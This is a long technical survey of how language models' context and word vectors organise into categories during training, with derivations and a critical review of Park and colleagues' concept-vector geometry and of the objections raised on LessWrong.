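The category share is small, and few other sets of ten categories would raise it much, because k-means already looks for groups that are as far apart as possible. For the same reason, k-means finds apparent groups in almost any data. Abrahao applied it to random point clouds with the same variances and correlations as the class means but no linguistic content. The categories of the real tokens were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as well separated as the groups in these clouds. Abrahao calls this ratio a lower bound, because the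 random clouds inherit the directions in which real categories differ.

These shares are evidence against collapse by next token. They do not test the 2024 theory of Zhao and colleagues, in which contexts collapse together if they have the same *set* of possible next tokens. Contexts followed by "dog" can have many different sets of possible next tokens, so that theory also predicts a good deal of variation among them.

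### The information floor

Some of this variation is necessary, because a model that gives "dog" a high probability in one context and a low probability in another must have different context vectors for the two. Abrahao used this to derive a lower bound on the variation for a category of two tokens.

Take all contexts in which the next word is "dog" or "trout". Let q be the model's probability of "dog", given that it is one of the two. Softmax makes q depend only on the difference between the two logits,

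$$m = u\cdot h, \qquad u = w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{trout}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Let $\bar q$ be the average of q over the contexts and R an upper limit on the length of u. The dispersion D is the average squared distance of the context vectors from their mean. The last ingredient is the conditional mutual information I, which measures how much the context reveals about the choice between the two words:

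$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[q\ln\frac{q}{\bar q} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\bar q}\right].$$

It is zero if q is the same in every context. The bound is

$$D \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\; I.$$

For example, suppose q is 0.9 in the half of the contexts that mention a yard and 0.1 in the half that mention a river. Then $\bar q$ is 0.5 and I is 0.37. Let R be 2. The proof has three steps.

1. Since $\ln x \le x-1$, the expression inside the average is at most $(q-\bar q)^2/(\bar q(1-\bar q))$. Averaging over contexts gives $\mathrm{Var}(q) \ge \bar q(1-\bar q)\,I$. In the example, the variance of q must be at least 0.09, and it is 0.16.
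2. The curve that turns m into q is never steeper than 1/4. Two contexts therefore differ in m by at least four times as much as in q, and $\mathrm{Var}(m) \ge 16\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$. In the example this requires a variance of at least 2.56. The actual values of m are 2.20 and -2.20, with a variance of 4.83.
3. Only the part of h along u affects m, so $\mathrm{Var}(m) \le R^2 D$. In the example, D must be at least 4.83/4, or 1.21.

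Chaining the three inequalities gives the bound, which is 0.37 in the example. The least dispersion that can produce these probabilities is 1.21, about three times the bound. The first two inequalities account for the gap, and the third is an equality if the contexts differ only along u.

The floor gets lower as the word vectors get longer, and doubling R cuts it to a quarter. It therefore rules out full collapse of the category only if R is finite, so it is consistent with the 2024 theory, in which the yard and river contexts end up with the same direction but the vectors grow without limit.

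The theorem also concerns the collapse of a category rather than a token, so the floor would still hold if all contexts followed by "dog" shared one vector and all contexts followed by "trout" shared another. In the example, soft labels prevent this because a yard context is sometimes followed by "trout" and a river context by "dog", so each word's class contains contexts of both types. Variation among contexts with the same next word accounts for 0.43, or 36 percent, of the minimum dispersion of 1.21, and the difference between the two class means accounts for the rest. If the context fully determined which word came next, the variation within each class could be zero.

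### Testing the link between dispersion and information

If information requires dispersion, categories in which the choice of word depends more on context might be more spread out. Abrahao tested this in four models, forming categories by part of speech and by k-means with 10, 20 and 50 groups. For each category, Abrahao computed I from the model's own probabilities and compared it with identity dispersion, the spread of the class means.

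The two were positively related in all 16 combinations, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.85 when there were more than ten categories. When Abrahao pooled the 50-group categories from all four models and controlled for each category's frequency, its number of tokens and how varied its words are overall, the correlation was 0.755. The result also held in all 12 combinations that covered the larger vocabulary, and with categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning.

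This result could be circular, because Abrahao computed I from the same word and context vectors whose spread it should predict, and vectors that are further apart can make the probabilities vary more. Two checks make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. An estimate of I from corpus word counts, without any model, gave a correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.70. For parts of speech, the information computed from one model predicted the identity dispersion of another in all twelve pairings, with a median correlation of 0.76, though this check had only about eleven categories per model.

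The total dispersion within a category, which is the quantity in the theorem, showed no consistent relation to I. According to Abrahao, context vectors also carry information for other parts of the prediction, which swamps the effect. This is plausible, but it means the theorem does not predict the link between information and identity dispersion, which is an empirical finding.

A more direct test measured the variance of the difference in logits between the two main tokens of a category. In all 286 pairs, the variance was above the bound from the first two steps of the proof. Because those steps are theorems, this only confirms that the calculation was right. But the median variance was 21 times the bound, so a model could meet the bound with far less variation than it has. The bound therefore doesn't establish how much of the variation among contexts is necessary.

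For categories of more than two tokens, the floor is a conjecture. Abrahao expects a similar proof to work, but with a much smaller constant. For a category of about 500 tokens, the bound would be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker and so of no quantitative use.

### Weight decay and the size of categories

The same paper derives a rule for the arrangement of the categories themselves. Weight decay adds up the squared lengths of all word vectors. For a category S with |S| tokens and mean word vector $\bar w$, this sum splits into

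$$\sum_{c\in S}\|w_c\|^2 = |S|\,\|\bar w\|^2 + \sum_{c\in S}\|w_c-\bar w\|^2 .$$

Moving the mean of 1,000 nouns away from the origin adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as moving the mean of 10 articles and pronouns by the same distance. Word frequency affects the loss but not the penalty. With two categories, the solution with the smallest penalty places the means on opposite sides of the origin, at distances inversely proportional to the number of tokens in each category, so the nouns' mean would be a hundred times closer to the origin. This puts the average of all the word vectors at the origin. With more categories, the inverse relation between distance and category size is only a tendency. The derivation also assumes that the choice of word within a category does not depend on context, which the measured information contradicts.

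In trained models, larger categories had shorter mean word vectors in all 24 combinations that Abrahao tested, with a median correlation of -0.54. It is unclear how much of this comes from weight decay, because Abrahao did not compare models trained with and without it. An average over more vectors also tends to be shorter anyway, because more of their differences cancel, and Abrahao reports no shuffled baseline for the word vectors.

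For the mean context vectors, Abrahao used a baseline that shuffled tokens of similar frequency between categories. In all 14 models, more frequent categories had means closer to the centre, with an average correlation of -0.61. The shuffled categories still gave -0.44, so individual word frequencies account for about 70 percent of the effect. Frequent categories also tended to point in more nearly opposite directions, but this tendency was just as strong in the shuffled categories.

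## Semantic structure during training: its rise, decline and partial return

Trained language models represent similarities in meaning, such as that between "trout" and "dog", even though most of their training labels are one-hot. One-hot labels alone would leave contexts followed by "trout" no closer to those followed by "dog" than to those followed by "rose". In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model given "Mary broke the" assigns higher probability to words for rigid, inanimate things of medium size.

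To find the origin of this structure, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on three artificial languages. Each context in these languages has only one continuation, but many contexts resemble each other in precisely known ways. The models predict only the last token of each input, which keeps the labels one-hot.

### Three artificial languages

Each context in the colour-shape language has three tokens. For example, the context "768", "dark red", "small circle" has the label "red circle". The number is an ID that occurs in no other context. There are 800 contexts and 8 labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. Each colour and shape appears in the contexts only as three variants, so there are tokens for three shades of red but none for "red" itself.

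The second language imitates simple sentences. The model is given a subject, a verb and some adjectives, and predicts the object. The subject and verb each belong to one of ten classes, and the two classes together determine the class of the object, much as "The cat devoured the" suggests tuna rather than a cookie. The verb classes follow a Zipf distribution, so a few are very common and most are rare.

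In the third language, brackets mark how tokens group into a tree, and every token belongs to a semantic category. The label has the category of the nearest token that c-commands it. In linguistics, one token c-commands another if the branch directly above the first also contains the second. In `((2(6))(4(((1)(3))(x))))`, the missing token x must have the category of 4, although 3 is closer in the text.

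### A template for meaning and a template for labels

To find out which similarities a model represents, Zhao and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It compares two descriptions of the same items by listing the similarity of every pair under each description and correlating the two lists. Here one list comes from the Gram matrix of the context vectors. The other comes from a template, either a semantic one that counts shared attributes or a label-only one that records whether two contexts have the same label. For a "red circle" context, the templates are:

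| | red circle | red square | red triangle | red star | blue circle | blue square | blue triangle | blue star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The semantic row averages 0.75. Subtracting this average leaves 1.25 for the same label, 0.25 for labels with one shared attribute and -0.75 for the rest. Dividing by 1.25 gives centred cosines of 1, 0.2 and -0.6. In a simplex of eight labels, every cosine between different labels would be -1/7, or -0.14.

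The semantic template describes a prism in four dimensions. The four shapes form a tetrahedron, with one copy for red and one for blue. The step from "red circle" to "red square" is the same as the step from "blue circle" to "blue square". A simplex with eight points has no such parallel steps and needs seven dimensions.

The two templates have a correlation of 0.71 over all pairs of contexts, because pairs with the same label are the most similar in both. A fully collapsed model would therefore still have a correlation of 0.71 with the semantic template, so only values well above that indicate semantic structure. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels, which are all equally similar in a simplex.

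### Early structure, late collapse

In the colour-shape language, the largest model (eight layers, 64 dimensions) had clear semantic structure by epoch 30. Each epoch was a single update on all 800 contexts, so this took 30 training steps. Some models reached a correlation of nearly 1 with the semantic template. This correlation then fell, while the one with the label-only template kept rising until training ended at epoch 10,000. The measure comparing pairs with different labels also rose early and fell later.

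The largest models matched the semantic template best at the beginning of training and the label-only template best at the end. Since 64 dimensions are plenty for eight labels, a shortage of dimensions cannot explain the early structure.

The second language produced a similar rise and fall, and width mattered more than depth. Because this language has imbalanced labels, the label-only template is the SELI geometry rather than the simplex. The models moved towards this geometry but did not fully reach it, and some similarity between different labels remained.

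The third language departs further from the pattern. Its semantic structure peaked later, and groups of contexts with the same category were still faintly visible at epoch 10,000. The narrowest models, with 8 and 16 dimensions, kept the most semantic structure. A simplex of this language's 16 labels fits into 16 dimensions but not 8, so a shortage of dimensions is not the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tree structure is harder to learn and favours an arrangement with fewer dimensions, but they leave this for future work.

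### Why shared tokens matter

The labels in these languages are one-hot only for whole contexts. The ID makes each context unique, but "dark red" occurs in about 130 of them. The unconstrained features model leaves this out, because nothing it learns from one context affects another. A real network has to compute its context vectors from tokens that many contexts share.

Zhao and colleagues built the simplest model with this property, which they call spherical bag-of-words. Every token t has a vector $e_t$, and the context vector is the sum of these vectors, scaled to length 1:

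$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in x} e_t}{\big\|\sum_{t \in x} e_t\big\|}.$$

Their two theorems assume that the class vectors $w_c$ form a fixed simplex and that only the token vectors are trained. They also assume a single token for each colour and shape, instead of three variants.

The first theorem describes the first step of gradient descent. It assumes that at the start the predictions are nearly uniform, the sums have nearly equal lengths, and the context vectors are nearly unrelated to their labels. Suppose there are m contexts per label, and labels c and c' share s(c, c') attributes. Then, up to a small error, the sum for a context with label c moves in the direction

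$$w_c + m \sum_{c'} s(c, c')\, w_{c'}.$$

With 100 contexts per label, a "red circle" context moves towards its own class vector with weight 201, of which the ID contributes only 1. It moves towards the class vectors of the four labels that share its colour or shape with weight 100, and towards the other three with weight 0. It moves towards the class vector of "red square", for example, because each "red square" example moves the vector for "red" in that direction, and every red context contains the vector for "red".

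Colour affects this first step more than shape does, because four labels share each colour and only two share each shape. By the formula, the change gives "red circle" a cosine of 0.43 with "red square" but -0.14 with "blue circle", whereas the semantic template has 0.2 for both. The change still has a correlation of 0.95 with the template.

By the second theorem, if training reaches a global minimum, all contexts with the same label share one vector, and the vectors for different labels form a simplex. Every context has its own ID token, so training can in principle put each context vector anywhere, as in the unconstrained features model. Among vectors of length 1, the one that points along the correct label's class vector has the lowest loss.

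This result depends on normalising the vectors. After the first step, the right label already has the largest logit, so without normalisation, lengthening the vectors would bring the loss down to zero without changing their directions. When their length is fixed at 1, training can lower the loss only by turning them, from 1.47 with the directions of the first step to 1.22 with those of the simplex. Zhao and colleagues report that without normalisation the model keeps its semantic geometry even at convergence. They regard scaling the vectors to length 1 as a stand-in for the normalisation in a transformer's last layer.

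The theorems cover the first step and the final state but not the training in between. In simulations, semantic structure in the model rose and fell as it did in the transformers, whether W was fixed or trained. Training W mainly delayed the transition. The model also ignores word order, so it cannot represent the third language.

### The category share in Pythia and OLMo-2

Abrahao measured the category share at successive checkpoints to see whether real models follow the same course. The category share is the fraction of variance that lies between categories of tokens, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The Pythia models and OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, have public checkpoints and were trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step.

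| | Pythia, several sizes | OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Start | about 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Early peak | 0.15 to 0.21, at steps 64 to 512 | 0.201, at about 1 billion tokens |
| Low point | 0.057 to 0.065, at steps 4,000 to 32,000 | 0.083, at 21 billion tokens |
| End | 1.5 to 1.8 times the low point in four of six sizes | 0.108, at 4 trillion tokens |

In Pythia, the share rose abruptly between steps 32 and 64 at every model size with checkpoints covering that period. Grammatical ability appeared soon afterwards. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement tests rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 60 to 2,000.

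The late recovery is less certain than the early peak. The share grew by only 12 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and in Pythia-1B it fell to 0.046, a decline Abrahao cannot explain. In OLMo-2, the share recovered to 0.124 by 1.3 trillion tokens and then slipped back to 0.108. The six Pythia sizes exclude Pythia-2.8B because all eight of its checkpoints were copies of the final model.

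Abrahao wrote down four criteria before extracting any trained OLMo-2 checkpoint. The model met three: an early peak in the category share, a low point with a later recovery, and an early dip and later rise in the variation among contexts with the same next token. For the fourth, the spread within categories relative to the distance between them had to grow by at least 30 percent from its early minimum, but it grew by 21 percent.

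Abrahao defined the categories by clustering the tokens of the final checkpoint, which favours checkpoints that resemble it and could itself produce a late recovery. But categories based on part of speech, which do not depend on any checkpoint, gave a similar curve that peaked at 0.128, fell to 0.050 and recovered to 0.084.

### A different kind of decline

The category share in Pythia and the semantic structure in the artificial languages both decline after an early peak, but for different reasons. Late in training, contexts with the same label become more alike in the artificial languages, as collapse theory predicts, but less alike in Pythia. The share of Pythia's variance that lies among contexts with the same next token was lowest around the early peak, at 0.66 to 0.68, and then rose above 0.83. Pythia therefore moves away from collapse during this decline. The category share can fall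 because the variation around the categories grows, even if the categories move no closer together.

Abrahao uses the information floor to explain the partial return. A model that uses context to choose between the words of a category needs some spread within that category, so the category can't dissolve into a symmetric arrangement. But the floor sets no minimum distance between categories. Abrahao also says that the data are consistent with this explanation but don't demonstrate it.

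The models trained on artificial languages saw the same contexts 10,000 times, while a language model trains mostly on new text. The bag-of-words model needs this repetition to form a simplex. The sum of a colour vector and a shape vector cannot produce one, even after scaling, so the model has to memorise a correction for each ID, which can improve later predictions only if that ID appears again. Transformers depend less on IDs because they can learn combinations such as "red and circle" directly. Zhao and colleagues leave training on fresh data to future work.

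Real text also contains short contexts that repeat, and these have soft labels. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the first ten or so tokens of each text help build the semantic structure or are too small a part of the training data to matter.

The last few tokens of a long context may have a similar effect. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) took contexts from a set of trivia questions and looked for the longest ending of each that also occurs in the training corpus. This ending had at most five tokens in 89 percent of cases. So even when a whole context is new, as it usually is, its last few words often occur in the corpus. Early in training, models predict mostly from word frequencies and then from pairs of adjacent words. A model that uses only the last word cannot distinguish two contexts that end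 in "the", so it effectively trains on one soft label for both. The early peak in Pythia could therefore come from shared next words, from shared tokens as in the bag-of-words model, or from both.

Li and colleagues also found changes of direction in the geometry of OLMo and Pythia models. They measured the effective rank of the context vectors, which is roughly the number of dimensions in use. If a fraction $p_i$ of the variance lies along direction i, the effective rank is

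$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

so ten equally strong directions give a value of 10. It fell during the first steps, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. During the growth phase, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text.

In a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, the final contraction appeared only when some classes were more frequent than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. The colour-shape language has balanced labels, and most of the models trained on it had at least as many dimensions as labels, so this setup may lack the conditions for the final contraction that real models go through. Nobody has yet compared the phases of effective rank with those of the category share on the same checkpoints.

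### Word vectors and individual words

Category shares describe context vectors, and word vectors develop differently during training. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared the word vectors in 339 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B with human ratings of word similarity and with grammatical categories. The correlation with one set of similarity ratings nearly reached its final value within 10,000 steps, about 7 percent of Pythia's training. Correlations with grammatical categories peaked early and then levelled off. Input and output embeddings behaved similarly.

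Papadimitriou and Prince found that the vectors of words with similar frequency moved closer together throughout training, while those of rare words kept traces of their random starting positions. In the last 85 percent of training, the largest changes were in rare, often technical words, which moved towards their inflected forms.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this early date, but its later date is weak evidence about when words with related meanings become neighbours. It found that Pythia's embeddings settled only after 100 billion tokens, about a third of the way through training, and concluded that models acquire meaning later than grammatical forms such as plurals. It measured the cosine between each word's embedding and its final embedding. That cosine stays low if all the vectors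 are still rotating together, even when the angles between words have already reached their final values. Papadimitriou and Prince compared distances between words, which such a rotation does not affect.

A third approach tests whether a simple classifier can recognise categories from word vectors. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 35 WordNet categories in Pythia-160M. Median accuracy was 50 percent (chance level) at the start of training and 87 percent at the end. By step 1,000, all 35 categories were recognisable, and accuracy in each was higher than in two null baselines, one with random sets of similar tokens and one with shuffled labels. For 33 of the categories, accuracy improved most between steps 128 and 1,000.

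This is later than the jump in the category share of context vectors at steps 32 to 64. He and colleagues found other signs that word vectors lag behind context vectors. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a classifier could identify almost perfectly from the context vector whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's accuracy in choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are" was still at chance.

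The timing depends partly on the learning rate of W. When He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in this rate, each fourfold increase halved the number of steps before the typical component of the word vectors peaked. The models' final losses differed by at most 0.06.

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) compared predictions instead of vectors. At each GPT-2 checkpoint, they measured how next-word predictions after "to the" or "with the" differed between verbs. Predictions for verbs of giving, such as "sell", diverged from those for verbs of motion, such as "walk", 50 steps before predictions began to differ among the verbs within either class. In a second pair of classes, both differences appeared at the same time. The difference between classes peaked by step 3,000, but the differences within each class kept growing until the end of training.

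This order does not follow automatically from the text. Jian and Manning also built a baseline that counts which words occur with each verb. As it processed more text, individual verbs of giving diverged from one another before the two classes separated.

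## Concepts as vectors and categories as polytopes

He and colleagues showed that a simple classifier can recognise WordNet categories from Pythia's word vectors, but not how the categories are arranged relative to each other. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed an arrangement in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. In their account, each category has its own vector, and the vector for a broad category, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the difference between it and the vector for a narrower category inside it, such as "mammal". They derived this from assumptions about how a concept should affect predictions, and tested it on 957 categories. Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that lists of random words pass many of the same tests.

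### Contrasts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a language model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its vector space. In the standard example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". An earlier paper by Park, Choe and Veitch, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), made this precise for concepts with such word pairs. It treats a concept as a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other. Sex and language are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

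Separable concepts should have perpendicular directions, but whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. For any invertible matrix A and any vector $w_0$, one can replace the word vectors and context vectors with

$$g_z = A(w_z - w_0), \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top} h(x).$$

The angles between vectors can change a lot, but the predictions don't change, because A cancels out of the logits and a shift shared by all word vectors doesn't affect the softmax.

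Park, Choe and Veitch choose coordinates in which separable concepts are perpendicular, and call the inner product in these coordinates the causal inner product. They assume that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the score on one concept is unrelated to the score on any concept separable from it. Under this assumption, the matrix A is the whitening transformation, which rescales the centred word vectors so that they have variance 1 in every direction. After whitening, the scores along two directions are uncorrelated exactly when the directions are perpendicular.

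### A vector for "is an animal"

The concept "is an animal" has no natural word pairs, so Park and colleagues define its vector by how it affects predictions. Adding the vector to a context vector should make animal words more likely to come next without changing their probabilities relative to each other. If it also made "dog" more likely relative to "trout", it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

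This requirement fixes many inner products. Adding a vector v to the context changes the difference between the logits of "dog" and "trout" by $v \cdot (g_{\text{dog}} - g_{\text{trout}})$. That change has to be zero, so "dog" and "trout" have the same inner product with v, and so do all other animals. By the same argument, all words for other things share a second, lower value, which a suitable choice of $w_0$ sets to zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length of the vector so that

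$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot g_z = \begin{cases} \|v_{\text{animal}}\|^2 & \text{if } z \text{ is an animal,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Geometrically, every animal word projects onto the tip of the animal vector, and every other word projects onto the origin.

Four words in four dimensions can satisfy this exactly:

| | Animal | Plant | Dog or trout | Rose or oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
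| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 |

The animal vector is (1, 0, 0, 0). Its inner product with "dog" and with "trout" is 1, its squared length, and its inner product with "rose" and with "oak" is 0.

### Child minus parent

One category is subordinate to another if all its words belong to the other as well. Park and colleagues prove that if both have concept vectors, then

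$$v_{\text{parent}} \cdot (v_{\text{child}} - v_{\text{parent}}) = 0.$$

The difference between the mammal vector and the animal vector represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. By definition, the animal vector must not affect this contrast, so it is perpendicular to the difference vector under the causal inner product.

In the example, the category that contains only "dog" has the concept vector (1, 0, 1, 0), the same as the word vector. Subtracting the animal vector, (1, 0, 0, 0), leaves (0, 0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to it.

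It also follows that the step from mammal to bird is perpendicular to both the animal vector and the step from plant to animal. Successive steps down the tree, such as from organism to animal and from animal to mammal, are perpendicular to each other. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up, so narrower categories have longer vectors. The vectors for siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" both contain the animal vector. If their other parts are perpendicular to each other and as long as the animal vector, the cosine between the mammal and bird vectors is 0.5.

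### Two meanings of "simplex"

A categorical concept has several mutually exclusive values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile. Park and colleagues represent it as a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are the vectors of the values. They prove that the polytope is a simplex if the model can give the values any combination of probabilities.

If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish were on one line, no movement along that line could raise the probability of fish without also changing the odds between mammal and bird. When the three vectors form a triangle, moving perpendicular to the mammal-bird side, towards the fish corner, raises the probability of fish and leaves those odds unchanged.

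A simplex in this sense is any figure whose k corners span k - 1 dimensions, so every triangle counts, however lopsided. The simplex ETF of neural collapse theory must also have all its corners equally far apart. Earlier, "dog", "trout" and "rose" appeared in two arrangements, one with all three equally far apart and one with the animals close together. Both are simplices in Park and colleagues' sense, so finding such a simplex in a language model does not show which arrangement the model has.

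### Testing 957 categories

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional representations. From WordNet they took 593 categories of nouns and 364 of verbs, and collected the single-token words that belong to each. WordNet isn't a perfect tree, so they merged each parent that had only one child with that child, and picked one parent for any category with several. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B with similar results.

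To estimate a concept vector, they used a form of linear discriminant analysis on the whitened word vectors. If $\mu$ is the average vector of the words in a category and $\Sigma$ their covariance, the estimate is

$$v = (u \cdot \mu)\, u, \qquad u = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mu}{\|\Sigma^{-1}\mu\|}.$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives little weight to directions in which the category's words differ. A plain average also works, but the projections of individual words onto it vary more.

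Park and colleagues first tested whether the category vectors exist. They estimated each one from 70 percent of a category's words and projected the remaining 30 percent onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1, the projections were close to 1 for the held-out words and close to 0 for random words. When they shuffled the word vectors among the tokens, the projections of the held-out words also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that the words in a WordNet category share a component, because a vector estimated from unrelated words could not be used to predict where the held-out words lie.

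A second test scaled the contrast between two parent categories to length 1 and added it to the context vector. The table shows the average change in the logit difference between words from the two categories, with the standard deviation over word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change between its own two sides | Change between two child categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal to reptile: -0.1 ± 1.2 |
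| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal to food: 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete to player: -0.2 ± 1.1 |

The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but it is weak evidence because random vectors would produce much the same table. For this test, Park and colleagues estimated the concept vectors from all the words, including those they then measured. Suppose that each side of the contrast has N words with unrelated whitened vectors, and that the concept vectors are plain averages. Each word contributes to its own average, which alone creates a difference of $\sqrt{2d/N}$ between the sides. With d = 2,048, that is 6.4 for 100 words a side and 14.3 for 20. The change between child categories would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The theory also requires a change of zero for every pair of child words, not just on average. The standard deviation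 in the first row is 1.2, and a shift of that size multiplies the odds between two words by 3.3.

Park and colleagues compared cosines between concept vectors with distances in WordNet. Categories close together in the WordNet tree had similar vectors, including siblings, which are categories with the same parent. When they shuffled the word vectors, two categories stayed similar only if one contained the other, because they still shared words. Siblings share hardly any words, so their similarity must come from the model.

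The final test measured the cosine between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. It was close to 0 for most nouns and verbs. The estimator may explain part of this result. For example, animals differ along the direction that separates mammals from birds, so the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ suppresses that direction in the animal vector, which pushes the cosine towards 0.

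### Toasters, penguins and jelly

In the LessWrong post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Satvik Golechha ran Park and colleagues' code on emotion words and on five meaningless categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The meaningless categories formed simplices, just as the animals had. Words for joy appeared perpendicular to words for sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. In a longer account from December 2024, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained the same pictures from an untrained model's random word vectors.

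The simplices can be explained without reference to language. Five points form a simplex unless they all lie in a space of three dimensions or fewer, which almost never happens by chance in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Random vectors in so many dimensions are also likely to be nearly perpendicular, because the cosine of the angle between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.02 in Gemma.

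The size of a simplex may still carry information. A commenter who repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. A component shared by animal words would produce this difference, because averaging a hundred unrelated vectors of equal length gives a vector a tenth as long but leaves a shared component at its full length.

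Park, the first author, replied in the comments that the plot of emotions showed the words for joy along an axis for sadness, with no vector estimated for joy. The theory predicts a value of 0 on that axis for any word outside the sadness category, such as "bliss" or "toaster". When Park estimated both vectors from the same lists, their cosine was 0.22. This is ten times the standard deviation for random directions, so the vectors for joy and sadness are somewhat similar rather than perpendicular or opposite. Golechha reports that Park and colleagues argue that some contexts should make both words more likely. "She was overcome with" is such a context, and under the theory of shared next words it would make the two vectors more similar. Golechha still worried about steering, which means adding a vector to change a model's behaviour, because subtracting sadness would not produce joy.

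Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines. A second version of the paper added the shuffled vectors described above and a comparison that paired each child with a randomly chosen parent.

### Which baseline is informative?

With a random parent, the cosine between child minus parent and parent was far from 0. Park took this as proof that the result for true parents is no accident of high dimensions. But suppose the child vector c and the random parent vector p are perpendicular and equally long. Then

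$$\cos(c - p,\, p) = \frac{-\|p\|^2}{\sqrt2\,\|p\|\cdot\|p\|} \approx -0.71.$$

The cosine is far from 0 because random vectors are nearly perpendicular. But a child made by adding random noise to its parent gives a cosine near 0, since the difference between the two vectors is the noise. The comparison shows that a child vector contains its parent's vector, which is expected when the parent's word list contains all the child's words.

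A better null keeps the child category inside the parent category and removes only the meaning. In Park's example, the child category is "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose the six word vectors are mutually perpendicular and have length 1, and each concept vector is the average of its words' vectors. The squared length of the parent is 1/6, and its inner product with the child is 3 · (1/3) · (1/6), which is also 1/6, so child minus parent is exactly perpendicular to parent. An appendix to the paper gives the general calculation, and the cosines for the shuffled vectors were near 0, which confirmed it.

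To break the nesting, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70 percent of the words for each category and re-estimated the vectors. The cosines for real vectors stayed near 0, while those for shuffled vectors moved to about -0.2. They take this as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning.

One can calculate the value of -0.2 too. If the parent has N words and the child n, the average inner product of the two estimates is still 1/N, but the squared length of the parent rises to 1/(0.7N) because it averages over fewer words. The cosine becomes

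$$\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{N/n - 0.4}},$$

which is -0.24 for a parent twice as large as the child and -0.19 for one three times as large. The shift comes from sampling noise in the parent vector. Real categories avoid it because their words share a component much larger than the noise, which the test on held-out words had already established.

A meaningless hierarchy could pass even the 70 percent test if the categories at the bottom were real. An example is a parent category called "animals or tools", where the two categories have the same number of words and their vectors, a and t, are perpendicular and equally long. The parent's average is (a + t)/2, and subtracting it from a leaves (a - t)/2. The inner product of these two vectors is $(\|a\|^2 - \|t\|^2)/4$, which is 0 because a and t are equally long, and drawing 70 percent of the words would barely change it.

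| Parent and child | Cosine of child minus parent with parent |
|---|---|
| Unrelated vectors of equal length | -0.71 |
| Random words, with the child's list inside the parent's | 0 |
| The same with separate 70 percent samples, parent twice as large | -0.24 |
| "Animals" inside "animals or tools" | about 0 |

So a natural parent and an invented one can both give a cosine near 0. We can tell them apart by the cosine between siblings, which would be 0 for animals and tools in this example but should be clearly positive for mammals and birds. The held-out projections and the sibling cosines are therefore the paper's best evidence that Gemma's word vectors follow WordNet, and the right angles add little.

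*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) repeated the orthogonality test and found cosines near 0 both in Gemma and in vectors computed from a simple model of how often words occur together. It again compared against shuffled parents, so the calculation of -0.71 applies here too.

### Does whitening matter?

Park and colleagues found right angles only after whitening Gemma's word vectors. When they centred the vectors without whitening them, the cosines between each parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference were not close to 0. Golechha and colleagues take this to suggest that whitening itself creates the right angles, since it pushes vectors as far apart as possible.

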